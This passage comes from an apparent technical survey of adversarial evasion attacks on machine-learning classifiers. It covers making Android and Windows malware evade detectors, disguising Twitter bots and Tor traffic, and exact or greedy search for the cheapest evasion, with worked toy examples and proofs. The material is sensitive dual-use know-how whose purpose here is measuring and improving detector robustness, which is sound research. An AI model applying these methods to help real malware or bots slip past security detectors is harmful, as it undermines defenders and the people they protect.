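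Real evaluations can also make this mistake if they assume that Android features can only go from 0 to 1. That assumption overlooks an attacker who can disguise parts of an app so that the detector no longer registers them. The DroidBreaker attack by Scano and colleagues both disguises parts of an app in this way and adds features.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on intrusion detection in industrial networks, credits the 2020 framework with explaining why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realizable ones. Theorem 1 supports this common reading when, as before, Ω admits everything that is feasible and the feature-space search finds the attacks that exist. If Ω is too narrow, as in the example with B and C, the feature-space rate can underestimate the realizable one.

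### A sufficient condition

An evasive vector is not enough to guarantee an evasive object, since the attacker may have no way to produce that vector. Theorem 2 therefore adds a second condition. A valid attack exists if

- some δ* that satisfies Ω gives f_t(x + δ*) < 0, and
- for every δ that satisfies Ω, there is a valid sequence 𝐓 with φ(𝐓(z)) = x + δ.

The proof starts with the first condition, which provides an evasive change δ*. Since δ* satisfies Ω, the second condition provides a valid sequence that produces an object with feature vector exactly x + δ*. The object therefore evades detection, with η = 0.

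Pierazzi and colleagues prove the theorem slightly differently. They assume that the attacker can change any single feature by any amount without changing the others. The attacker can then apply the non-zero entries of δ* one at a time. The assumption roughly holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently. It is stronger than the second condition, although they present it as another way to write that condition. For example, an Ω that allows x3 and x5 to change only together could satisfy the second condition through transformation A, even though A cannot change either feature alone.

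Even the weaker version of the condition is stronger than necessary for an attack to exist. The attacker needs only one evasive change that works, even if the other permitted changes are impossible. Under an Ω that only requires features to stay 0 or 1, the toy example fails the second condition because the attacker can't clear x1 without destroying the malicious function and can't set x3 alone. An attack still exists through B and C.

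Pierazzi and colleagues require this much because a suitable transformation might exist without the attacker ever discovering it. They describe the second condition as the attacker's ideal scenario, in which the attacker knows transformations that can produce any permitted change. The conditions of Theorem 2 therefore cover both what is possible and what the attacker knows, although its conclusion covers only what is possible.

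The relationship between the two theorems is clearer if R stands for the set of all feature changes that valid sequences can produce:

R = {φ(𝐓(z)) − x : 𝐓(z) ⊨ Γ}

By definition, a problem-space attack exists exactly when R contains a change that brings f_t below 0. Theorem 1 requires every change in R to satisfy Ω, and the second condition of Theorem 2 requires every change that satisfies Ω to be in R. Using both theorems therefore requires an Ω that matches R exactly. For the toy detector, R has only eight members, one for each combination of A, B and C, including the empty one. For real software, R is usually far too large to list. In practice, the theorems are more informative the closer Ω is to R.

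Corollary 2.1 covers the case where the second condition holds for only some of the features. The attacker can then restrict the search to those features, and any evasive vector found there corresponds to a valid object, because Theorem 2 applies to the smaller space.

In the toy example, C clears x2 and B sets x4, each without changing any other feature. The attacker can therefore search over these two changes and will find (1,0,0,1,0), with a score of −0.5. This restricted search misses the better score of −1.5, which requires A. A failed search is also weak evidence that no attack exists. An attacker who considered only x4 would find nothing, for the same reason that the analyst who used the narrow Ω reached the wrong conclusion.

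### Building validity into the transformation

A second family of frameworks starts with transformations that are supposed to be valid. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) developed one for attacks on Windows malware detectors. It defines a manipulation function h(z,t), which takes a program z and a list of settings t and returns another program that, by definition, works and behaves like the original. For example, if the manipulation appends bytes to the file, t lists the values of those bytes.

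The attacker then looks for the settings that minimise

F(t) = L(f(φ(h(z,t))), y)

Here f is the detector's output, y is the label for legitimate programs and L is a loss that gets smaller as the program looks more legitimate. The function h takes the place of the available transformations and the tests of preserved behaviour, so the attacker can try any t in the permitted range. The formula has no explicit "subject to Γ" condition and no separate terms for plausibility or robustness to preprocessing.

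Demetrio and colleagues adopted this form to avoid two weaknesses in earlier attacks. Some attacks made invasive changes and had to run every candidate in an emulator or sandbox to check that it still worked, which took a lot of computing. Others changed only parts of the file that do nothing, which was fast but limited what they could achieve. Demetrio and colleagues instead used a richer set of manipulations designed to be safe. Their approach therefore depends on the safety of h, which is still an empirical claim. DroidBreaker uses the same form, and 46 of 50 altered apps passed its strictest behaviour test.

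When the attacker wants to follow a gradient, something very like η appears again. Demetrio and colleagues describe white-box attacks in two stages. The first finds an ideal vector x* in the feature space. The second looks for the settings whose real program comes closest to it:

t* = arg min ‖x* − φ(h(z,t))‖²

They illustrate the projection analogy with a calculation for MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and represents each possible byte value as a point. In a simplified two-dimensional version, byte 0 might sit at (1,2) and byte 1 at (1,5). The optimisation may move a byte from (1,2) to (1,4.5), which doesn't correspond to any byte value. The attacker has to use the nearest real one, byte 1, which differs from the optimised point by (0,0.5). This difference may weaken or undo the evasion, so the attacker may have to repeat both stages. Pierazzi and colleagues had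 set η to zero for an attack that appended bytes to evade the same detector, but by this account η is small and not necessarily zero.

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, extended the idea beyond Windows to any domain in which an analyst can define a suitable h. For example, if h rotates an image, t is a single angle. They also added a limit g(t) ≤ ε, where g measures the size of the change in a way that suits the domain. For spam, g could be the number of altered words, and for Windows programs they count the bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. They recast earlier attacks on images, speech, spam, PDF files and Android apps in these terms.

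Once h guarantees validity, the attacker can also use standard optimisation methods. Rando, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection*, fix the amount of injected content in advance and convert its bytes to real numbers. The attacker changes those numbers freely and converts them back to bytes before testing the program. The search then runs over real vectors, and the attacker can estimate the gradient from the detector's responses. Rando and colleagues prove a bound on how many queries this search needs to approach a stationary point (one where small changes no longer improve the result) of a smoothed version of F.

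The theorem does not guarantee evasion, because the program at a stationary point may still be flagged. The proof also assumes that small changes to the numbers produce proportionally small changes in F. In the experiments, the conversion back to bytes drops the fractional part of each number, so F stays flat until a number crosses the next integer and can then jump. Such an F meets the assumption only if it is constant. The experiments may still show that the method works well, but the theorem does not strictly cover the version tested.

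### Computing side effects in advance

Pierazzi and colleagues argued that an attacker generally cannot compute the exact effect of η on the attack objective beforehand. They limited this claim to cases where φ is neither invertible nor differentiable and real objects look very different from their feature vectors. These cases include most software. Scano and colleagues dispute this claim for Drebin. Their framework again uses a function h(z,t), but each entry of t is now 1 if the attacker applies a particular transformation and 0 if not. At most λ entries may be 1.

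The encoding matrix E, which records what each transformation does to each feature, then predicts the result:

x′ = x + Π(Et)

The product Et sums the columns of the chosen transformations. The operator Π trims the total so that x′ stays a valid feature vector. Π is needed when two transformations add the same feature, because the sum would be 2 and a binary feature can only be 0 or 1.

For the toy detector, E and the weights are as follows:

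| Feature | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| x3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| x4 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| x5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As calculated earlier, wᵀE = (−1, −1, −1), so all three transformations are equally good. Each column of E already includes the side effects, so they no longer appear unexpectedly after the search.

Scano and colleagues give a three-feature example in which side effects change the attacker's choice. The attacker may apply only one transformation. The one that hides the second feature also adds the third, which cancels the benefit. The product wᵀE is (−0.5, 0), so the attacker should choose the other transformation, even though hiding the second feature looks best from the weights alone.

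For a linear detector whose transformations don't overlap, E also determines whether an attack exists. The attacker adds the λ most negative entries of wᵀE to the original score and checks whether the result is below 0. The toy object starts at 1.5 and each transformation removes 1 point, so an attack exists if λ is at least 2. This test is exact for the transformations in E, whereas Theorems 1 and 2 each give only a necessary or only a sufficient condition.

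When two transformations set the same feature, the effect of one can depend on whether the attacker has already applied the other. Suppose that B also set x5. On its own, B would then change the score by −1 + 1 = 0 and appear useless. But if the attacker has already applied A, x5 is already 1 and B lowers the score by 1. For non-linear detectors, Scano and colleagues recompute the gradient after each round of changes.

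Estimating E is easiest when each feature records whether a named item, such as a permission or a web address, is present, so string matching is enough for Drebin. Hiding a feature takes more care than adding one, because the feature stays at 1 as long as anything in the app still triggers it. Scano and colleagues treat up to five components that must be hidden together as one transformation and drop larger groups. E therefore has to be worked out for each app, at least where features are removed.

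Estimation is harder for n-grams and other statistical features because, according to Demetrio and colleagues, the link between an edit and its effect on the vector is unclear. The effect on an n-gram feature can depend on the bytes on either side of the edit, which the transformation does not determine. When Scano and colleagues cannot determine E exactly, they approximate it, and if unexpected side effects appear, they apply transformations one at a time and keep only those that improve the result. Their black-box attack doesn't use E. It changes the app, queries the detector and learns from the score.

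*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack on network traffic that can only alter outgoing packets as the sender transmits them, before the connection is complete. The attack predicts the connection's feature values with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from partial measurements, and uses the prediction to choose its next change. It evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time, so a forecast of the features can be useful even without an exact E.

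Pierazzi has since worked with a model closer to the later view. REPLICANT, which he co-wrote with McFadden and others, gives the attacker a finite capability set and treats the effect of each modification on the attacker's features as known in advance. In the paper's black-box experiments, the target may compute different features, and knowing how a modification affects the attacker's features does not reveal how it affects the target's.

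### Estimated and actual changes in the 2020 attack

In their 2020 Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues tried to anticipate the side effects of inserting benign code. They inserted each piece of code into a minimal app and recorded which features appeared, leaving out the three that the minimal app already had. They then predicted that the modified malicious app would have its original features plus those recorded for the inserted pieces.

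Scano and colleagues tested how accurate these predictions were. They repaired the published code, ran it on Android malware that the detectors had caught and compared the predicted number of feature changes with the number in the finished apps. They also ran DroidBreaker on the same two detectors. The averages were:

| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, predicted | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 2020 attack, actual | 20.7 | 26.6 |
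| DroidBreaker, actual | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The 2020 attack changed about four times as many features as predicted on Drebin and twice as many on Sec-SVM. The excess was similar, 15.7 and 13.3 features, although the predicted number of changes was much higher for Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues attribute the excess to FlowDroid, which imports supporting classes along with the transplanted code. The predictions did not include these imports. On the same detectors, DroidBreaker needed no more changes than a pure feature-space attack, which has no side effects.

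These counts come from a version of the attack with one repair, which let the apps build. Scano and colleagues later made a second repair to remove unnecessary classes that FlowDroid had added and that stopped the apps from running. A version that produces running apps may therefore have somewhat fewer side effects than the table shows.

The comparison supports both sides of the dispute about prediction, because whether an attacker can know η in advance depends on the transformations as well as on the detector. Scano and colleagues accept that an attacker cannot feasibly estimate FlowDroid's imports beforehand, much as Pierazzi and colleagues said of side effects in general. DroidBreaker avoids the problem by using small transformations with predictable effects.

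A large η did not make the 2020 attack fail, either. Every app built with the repaired code evaded detection, even though most of the feature changes on Drebin were unplanned. The count of side-effect features does not measure their weights, and many of them may have had little effect on the score.

It also misses changes that the detector doesn't record. On average, the 2020 attack altered 913.5 components of an app and increased its size by 23.87%, while DroidBreaker altered 8.6 components and added 0.17%. Both detectors used a reduced set of 10,000 features, so most of the transplanted material never appeared in η. A detector with a different feature mapping could record much more of it.

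## Attacks as cheapest paths through a graph of transformations

Counting altered features or components roughly measures how much an attack changes, but not what the changes cost the attacker. The four-constraint definition, Γ, also leaves out cost, and its best attack on the toy detector applies A, B and C at a total cost of 7. An attacker who only wants to get past the detector can apply only B and C, at a cost of 4. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) provides a framework for this attacker. It treats the objects the attacker could make as nodes in a graph and searches for the lowest-cost path to one that the classifier mislabels.

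### The transformation graph

A transformation graph G = (V, E, ω) has one node in V for each object the attacker can make. An edge in E runs from x to x′ if a permitted transformation turns x into x′. The weight ω(x, x′), which must be positive, is the price of that transformation. A chain of transformations is a path through the graph, and its cost is the sum of its edge weights:

W(x_1 → x_2 → … → x_n) = ω(x_1, x_2) + ω(x_2, x_3) + … + ω(x_{n−1}, x_n)

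Several paths may lead to the same object, so C_G(x, x′) stands for the cost of the cheapest one. The attacker then solves

x* = arg min C_G(x, x′), subject to goal(x′) and x′ being reachable from x

The condition goal(x′) holds if the classifier puts x′ in the target class with the confidence the attacker wants. Kulynych and colleagues call the cost of x* the minimal adversarial cost, written c* below.

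The analyst has to define the graph before the attack, which includes deciding which objects are valid. A program that no longer works should have no node. The framework doesn't include separate constraints for plausibility or robustness to preprocessing, although an analyst could delete the nodes that fail such tests. The graph doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same graph can be used against several detectors.

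The toy detector's graph has eight nodes, one for each combination of A, B and C. Four of them evade detection: B with C costs 4, A with either B or C costs 5, and all three together cost 7. Therefore c* = 4.

### Why distance is a poor measure of cost

Most research on provable robustness measures the attacker's effort as a p-norm of the change in the feature vector. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. A classifier counts as robust at x if it makes the same decision for every vector within a given distance of x.

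Kulynych and colleagues object that many of the vectors within that distance correspond to no real object. Even between two real objects, the distance may be a poor measure of the work needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a detector sorts the number of tweets on an account into 20 ranges and encodes the range as 20 bits, only one of which is 1. Moving the account up by one range switches one bit off and another on, for an L1 distance of 2. Moving it up by ten ranges also changes two bits, so the distance is again 2, although the attacker has to write far more tweets. In a graph whose edges each move the account by one range, the second change takes ten steps instead of one.

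*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) adds an example from fraud detection. A fraudster can raise a payment from $200 to $2,000 or send it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. The second change has no natural numerical distance, and there is no reason to keep the first small enough to escape notice. The fraudster cares about how much each change costs and how much money it brings in. A norm also counts increases and decreases equally, whereas an attacker may find it easy to buy more tweets and hard to have old ones deleted.

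### Earlier attacks as settings of one search

With the problem in this form, the attacker can use standard pathfinding algorithms. Best-first search keeps a queue of objects that it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the best-ranked object from the queue. If the classifier mislabels that object, the search stops. Otherwise, it expands the object by adding every object one transformation away to the queue.

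The algorithms differ in how they rank the queue and how much of it they keep. In the table, g(x) is the lowest cost found so far of reaching x from the start, and h(x) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost.

| Algorithm | Ranks objects by | Keeps | Finds the minimum cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | g | Whole queue | Yes |
| A* | g + h | Whole queue | Yes, if h never overestimates |
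| Weighted A* | g + εh, with ε > 1 | Whole queue | Within a factor of ε, if h never overestimates |
| Greedy best-first search | h | Whole queue | No guarantee |
| Beam search | Any of these | Best few objects | No guarantee |
| Hill climbing | Any of these | Best object only | No guarantee |

This table uses g, but Kulynych and colleagues' own summary of these algorithms gives only the weight of the latest edge. That is presumably shorthand, because the guarantees require the total weight of the whole path. A search that used only the latest edge would choose four steps of weight 1 each over a single step of weight 2.

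Many earlier attacks are hill climbing with different edges and rankings. The Android attack by Grosse and colleagues flips one bit at a time and uses the classifier's gradient to choose the bit. Gao and colleagues change, insert or delete characters in a text and use the classifier's confidence to guide the edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues also edit characters and words but keep several candidates, which makes their attack a beam search. Of the eight earlier attacks that Kulynych and colleagues recast as graph searches, only the one by Overdorf and colleagues guarantees the minimum cost, because it searches every option in a credit-scoring problem. Evolutionary attacks, such as Xu and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, do not fit the scheme because they do not extend a path step by step. More recently, McFadden and colleagues instead train a policy to pick the modifications, so the attacker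 does not have to run a new search for every app.

Hill climbing can miss the minimum-cost path even in the toy example. A, B and C each lower the score from 1.5 to 0.5, so an attacker who looks only at the score has no reason to avoid A. Starting with A leads to a total cost of 5 instead of 4, and hill climbing can't backtrack because it has already discarded the nodes it would need.

### Why A* finds the cheapest attack

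Uniform-cost search avoids this mistake by exploring objects strictly in order of cost, but it may have to explore a great many. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of an account with two features, each of which can go up or down by one at most 30 times. They bound the number of nodes at 4^30 and calculate that a search taking a nanosecond per node could last 36 years. This bound is far too high because it counts sequences of moves. There are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts, and the algorithm remembers which ones it has visited. The search space does become very large with many features, however, since ten features with 20 levels each give about 10 trillion combinations.

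A* reduces the work by adding an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate is an admissible heuristic if it never exceeds the true remaining cost from any node. For the toy detector, h = 2·max(s, 0) is admissible, because every transformation lowers the score by one point and costs at least 2. The search then sees these values:

| Node | Cost so far, g | Estimate, h | g + h |
|---|---|---|---|
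| Start | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| After B and C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After A and B, or A and C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A* expands the start, then B and C. The node after A now ties with the finished attack at 4. If A* breaks ties by the lower estimate, it selects the finished attack and stops. Uniform-cost search ranks nodes by g alone, so it also expands the node after A, at cost 3, before it reaches the attack at cost 4. Both searches return B and C. A* saves only one node here, but in a large graph the estimate can rule out whole regions.

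To prove that A* returns a minimum-cost attack, assume that the graph is finite and contains an attack, and let c* be the minimum cost of any attack in it. Suppose that A* is about to return an object whose cost exceeds c*.

1. Take any cheapest path from the start to a mislabeled object. Some node n on this path is still in the queue at its lowest possible cost. The start enters the queue at cost 0, and whenever the search expands a node on the path at its lowest cost, the next node on the path enters the queue at its own lowest cost.
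2. Since h never overestimates, g(n) + h(n) is at most c*.
3. The object that A* is about to return already evades the classifier, so its estimate is 0 and its total is its actual cost, which is above c*.
4. A* always takes the lowest total, so it must take n first. This contradicts the supposition.

Step 1 requires the search to put a node back in the queue when it finds a lower-cost path to it, as the algorithm of Kulynych and colleagues does. Uniform-cost search is the special case in which h is always 0. For weighted A*, the same argument gives g(n) + εh(n) ≤ εc*, so the result costs at most ε times the minimum.

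An estimate that is too high can invalidate step 2 of the proof. If the estimated remaining cost after B or C in the toy search were 4, those nodes would each total 6, and A* would go through A instead and return an attack with a cost of 5.

### Getting an estimate from a continuous relaxation

An attacker rarely knows the true remaining cost, so they must estimate it by solving an easier problem whose answer cannot be higher. A common choice is a continuous relaxation, which lets quantities that must be whole numbers take fractional values too.

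In the toy example, let a, b and c be 1 if the attacker applies transformations A, B and C, respectively, and 0 if not. The attack's total cost is 3a + 2b + 2c, and it succeeds if a + b + c exceeds 1.5. With whole transformations, the lowest-cost choice is B and C, with a total of 4. If the attacker could apply fractions of transformations, all of B and half of C would bring the score down to the threshold at a cost of 3, which is the estimate given at the start. Every real attack is also allowed in this relaxed problem, so the minimum cost of the relaxed problem can't be higher than that of the real one.

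Kulynych and colleagues relax the feature vectors instead of the transformations. They assume that each edge costs the distance between the vectors at its two ends, under some norm. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest evasive vector when the features can take any real values. For any evasive object x* in the graph,

r(x) ≤ ‖x − x*‖ ≤ C_G(x, x*)

The first inequality holds because x* is one of the vectors over which r minimizes. The second is the triangle inequality, which means a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the straight line. So r(x), or any lower bound on it, is an admissible heuristic.

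For a linear classifier with weights w and score f(x), this distance has a simple formula:

r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

If the edges use the L1 norm, then p = 1 and the denominator is the largest absolute weight. For the toy detector, the estimate is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. This is still a valid lower bound for the toy costs, because each transformation costs more than the L1 distance it covers, but it is weak. After any single transformation the estimate drops to 0.25, so the node after A has an estimated total cost of 3.25, and A* expands it before reaching the attack at cost 4. A* therefore does the same work here as uniform-cost search.

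Other classifiers require more computation. Formal verification can compute r(x) or bound it from below for some neural networks. A faster option is to treat the classifier as linear near x and divide its score by the size of its gradient, but this can overestimate the distance and so lose the guarantee.

### The Twitter-bot study

Kulynych and colleagues tested the framework on a classifier that decides whether a Twitter account is a bot. Their data covered 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers as of April 2016. The features included an account's age, how many tweets and replies it had, and the kinds of app it posted from. A logistic regression, a linear classifier, labeled 88% of accounts correctly, compared with 65% for the random baseline. The researchers then searched for attacks on the 41 test accounts that the model had labeled as bots.

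Each numerical feature was divided into 20 ranges. One transformation moved a feature to a neighbouring range, and another added or removed one kind of app. Every edge had an L1 length of 2, so the number of changes along a path was half its total L1 length.

An attacker needed 2.2 changes on average to flip the decision, and 3.9 to make the classifier at least 75% confident that the account was human. The minimum costs in the graph were up to 26 times the continuous distance r(x) in the basic attack, and up to 486 times in the high-confidence attack. An evaluation that used r(x) as the attacker's cost would therefore have made some accounts look much easier to disguise than they were in the graph.

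A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search, but its advantage depended heavily on the norm. Under L1, its estimate of the remaining cost averaged 2.18 and each step cost 2, so the estimate was informative. Under L∞, the estimate averaged 0.059 and each step cost 1, and A* took about as long as uniform-cost search.

Weighted A* with ε = 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude and still found the minimum cost for every account in the basic attack. In an earlier version of the paper, Kulynych and colleagues raised ε to 1,000, and the worst attack still cost only 1.5 times the minimum. Hill climbing, which has no guarantee, also found the minimum every time in the basic attack and exceeded it by at most 20% in the high-confidence one. On this classifier, then, the guarantee hardly improved the attacks, but it did show that the graph contained no lower-cost ones.

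The guarantee also applies only to the classifier under attack. The lowest-cost adversarial examples against the logistic regression evaded four other models trained on the same data between 38% and 74% of the time. The high-confidence examples, which changed more, evaded them at least 84% of the time.

The nodes in this study were feature vectors, and the researchers altered no actual accounts. Each transformation changed only one feature. The data included both the kinds of app an account used and the total number of apps, so the graph contains accounts with several kinds of app but a total of one. It also includes transformations that make an account younger. Even a provably cheapest path can therefore end at an account that nobody could create.

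A second graph more closely matched what a bot operator could do. It allowed only increases in tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet. Its costs were the prices online services charged, about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet.

| Attack | Accounts with any attack | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the decision | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
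| At least 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The costs cover only the accounts for which an attack existed. Kulynych and colleagues present them as lower bounds, since they include only the price of reaching the bottom of the next range. Some are probably far below the true cost. As described, the calculation multiplies the rise in a feature by the price of one item, but likes per tweet is an average, so raising it by one on an account with 100 tweets takes about 100 likes.

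### The website-fingerprinting study

In the other study, the classifier is the threat and the user wants to evade it. The setting is website fingerprinting, in which someone watching encrypted traffic can often guess which website a person is visiting from the pattern of packets.

Kulynych and colleagues used 18,004 recordings of traffic on the anonymity network Tor, half from 90 censored websites and half from 5,000 other popular sites. A non-linear classifier picked out visits to the censored sites with 97.8% accuracy. The researchers tried to disguise 577 flagged recordings, each with fewer than 2,000 packets. Each node in their graph was a complete recording, and each edge added one dummy packet at a cost of 1. The graph had no edges that removed packets, because removing them would have damaged the page.

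The classifier interpolates between packet counts when it computes its features, so edge costs no longer have a simple relationship to distance in the feature space. The researchers therefore had no admissible heuristic and used hill climbing guided by the classifier's score. This disguised every recording, adding 12 packets on average and at most 52. Existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and all but those with the highest overhead worked only 70% to 80% of the time.

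Hill climbing is not guaranteed to find the minimum, so 12 packets is an upper bound on the average minimum number needed. The comparison also favours the new method because it tailored each disguise to one known classifier and worked from the finished recording, whereas a user has to add packets while the page is still loading. The researchers did not test the disguises against another classifier.

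### Exact search on tree ensembles

Researchers can find the cheapest evasive vector without an explicit graph when the classifier is a tree ensemble, a widely used kind made up of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features and ends at a leaf with a number, and the ensemble adds up these numbers to get its score. The score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

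Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. The solver minimises the distance from the original vector. Some variables record the answers to the trees' questions, and others mark which leaf each tree reaches. The constraints keep the answers consistent (a value below 3 is also below 5), select one leaf per tree and require the sum of the trees' outputs to cross the decision threshold.

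The analyst can add constraints that link features. In the toy example, the constraints x1 = 1 and x3 = x5 describe the eight reachable vectors exactly, and with them the program would return B and C. Kantchelian and colleagues worked in feature space and described their result as a worst-case lower bound on the effort of evasion.

They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of N logical clauses. Each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and −N if it is false. The sum of the trees' outputs is positive only if every clause is true, so finding an input with a positive sum solves the 3-SAT problem.

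Many practical cases were still solvable. Kantchelian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and searched for the smallest evasive change to each of 100 images. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, with error rates of 0.25% or less, but they were the easiest to evade under all four distances tested.

The researchers then retrained one ensemble on more than 11 million evasive images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The new ensemble seemed the most robust of all the models when measured by the number of pixels an attack must change, but it was easier to evade than before when measured by L1, L2 and L∞ distances. The first finding is uncertain because the solver had not finished after a day. The figures reported for the new ensemble and its closest rival come from the best attacks found, and attacks that change fewer pixels may exist.

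Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) sped up these searches in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They noticed that attacks on the same ensemble keep changing the same few features, so they cut out the parts of each tree that depend on other features and search what remains. This made the exact method 9 times faster on average. Any attack they find on the smaller trees also works on the full ensemble, but a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, because an attack may need one of the excluded features. They therefore run the full search whenever the shorter one fails.

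*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied the exact method to detectors of network attacks. The detectors used statistics about each connection, and the simulated attacker could change 42 of them, such as packet sizes and timing. When the attacker could roughly double a typical statistic, two tree ensembles still detected 99.7% of attacks against a heuristic search. The exact method confirmed their robustness scores.

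That result holds only for the changes Zaro allowed. The threat model kept all statistics about the server's replies fixed, but a server may reply differently to different requests, so a real attack can fall outside the permitted range. When Zaro trained the detectors without one family of attacks at a time and tested them on the missing family, average detection fell to 76.2% for one ensemble and 40.2% for the other. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) states more generally that an exact search that finds no attack proves a model robust under the defined attack model.

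Other certificates have a similar problem with units. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adds random noise to groups of features during training and use, and estimates how much noise each program's classification can withstand. To convert that figure into attacker effort, an analyst would also have to know how far a given amount of effort can move the features.

### What a greedy attack can guarantee

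Exact search is often too slow for text, where an attacker can replace many words in many ways. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore asked how well a greedy attack is guaranteed to perform. They limited the attacker to m changes and maximised the target class's score. This reverses the problem of Kulynych and colleagues, who fix the goal and minimise the cost of reaching it.

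Let f(S) be the best score the attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set S. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that changing one more word helps at most as much after many changes as after few:

f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y) whenever X ⊆ Y and x is not in Y

If f is submodular, an attacker who always makes the most helpful next change achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible improvement.

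That may not be enough to evade the classifier. Two transformations can lower the toy score by at most 2 points, and evasion requires a reduction of more than 1.5. The bound guarantees a greedy attacker a reduction of only 1.26, although the attacker achieves the full 2 points here because the transformations' effects are additive.

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified neural networks. One processes a text in windows that do not overlap, and the proof considers only replacements that increase the output of every internal filter. The other passes a single number from word to word. Their experiments used more complicated networks. One switched off units at random while classifying, which the theorem excludes, and the other passed 512 numbers from word to word.

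The attacks still worked well. Rewording sentences and replacing up to 20% of words cut the second network's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5% on fake news and from 99.7% to 31.1% on spam. When attacks on the first network could only replace words, the ordinary greedy method succeeded on 28.4% of news articles, while a variant that used the gradient to choose five words at a time succeeded on 45.4%. Lei and colleagues suggest that the random switching hid the effect of changing one word. The 63% bound applies to the ordinary method, so it does not explain why the variant did better.

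### Attackers who count profit

Kireev and colleagues adapted the graph framework to attackers with money at stake. A cost-bounded attacker has a budget and accepts any evasive object within it. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if the gain from an attack exceeds its cost by at least some margin τ. If the gain g is fixed in advance, this attacker has a separate budget of g − τ for each object, so a fraudster will spend more to disguise a payment of $2,000 than one of $200.

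The attack is hill climbing with a better ranking, which divides the improvement in the classifier's score by the cost of the change. In the toy example, this ratio is 1/3 for A and 1/2 for both B and C, so the attacker picks B and C, for the minimum total cost of 4.

Kireev and colleagues compared this greedy method with uniform-cost search on real data. The median greedy attack cost no more than the minimum, and the average overhead was 1.8 times. But for a few objects the greedy attack cost more than 100 times the minimum, so an analyst who treated its cost as the minimum would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness there.

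The best defence depended on which attacker the defender expected. On home loan data, training against an attacker with a fixed budget sometimes increased the profit of an attacker who weighed cost against gain. Training against the second kind of attacker helped against both.

### Minimum cost as a measure of robustness

c* is the smallest budget that can get a particular object past the detector. The share of malicious objects with c* at or below a given budget is therefore the highest success rate an attacker with that budget could achieve. The toy object is safe from any attacker with a budget below 4. With the monotonic version of the toy detector, no path leads to an evasive node, so c* is infinite and no budget is large enough for evasion.

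A blunter way to make the cost infinite is to ignore every feature the attacker can change, which Kireev and colleagues used as a baseline. On Twitter bot data, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so they saw no room for a better defence. On home loan data, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% expected from random guessing.

An average of c* can be misleading. In the dollar-cost Twitter study, the average of $35.70 excludes the 30% of accounts that could not evade the classifier, and it doesn't show that one account could evade it for only two cents.

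Defenders also need to know whether a reported cost is an upper or a lower bound. An attack found by hill climbing gives an upper bound on the minimum cost of evasion, which is useful to an attacker, but a defender wants a lower bound. Unlike hill climbing, A* can provide one even if it runs out of time. By step 2 of the proof, the queue always contains a node whose total is at most c*, so the lowest total in the queue is a lower bound on c*. If the toy search stopped after expanding only the start, the defender would already know that evasion costs at least 3.

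All these bounds depend on the graph. Leaving out a transformation can only raise the calculated minimum. Without C, for example, the lowest-cost attack on the toy detector would appear to cost 5, and the defender would be overconfident. Adding a transformation that doesn't really work can only lower the minimum. If the graph let the attacker clear x1 at a cost of 1, evasion would appear to cost 1, although the resulting program would be useless. A defender who wants a safe lower bound should therefore include doubtful transformations and set costs low. Kireev and colleagues likewise note that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not the exact figures.

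Simplifying the graph to make the search manageable can also exclude low-cost attacks. Kireev and colleagues restrict continuous features to values on a grid, and they note that a coarse grid may miss lower-cost attacks.

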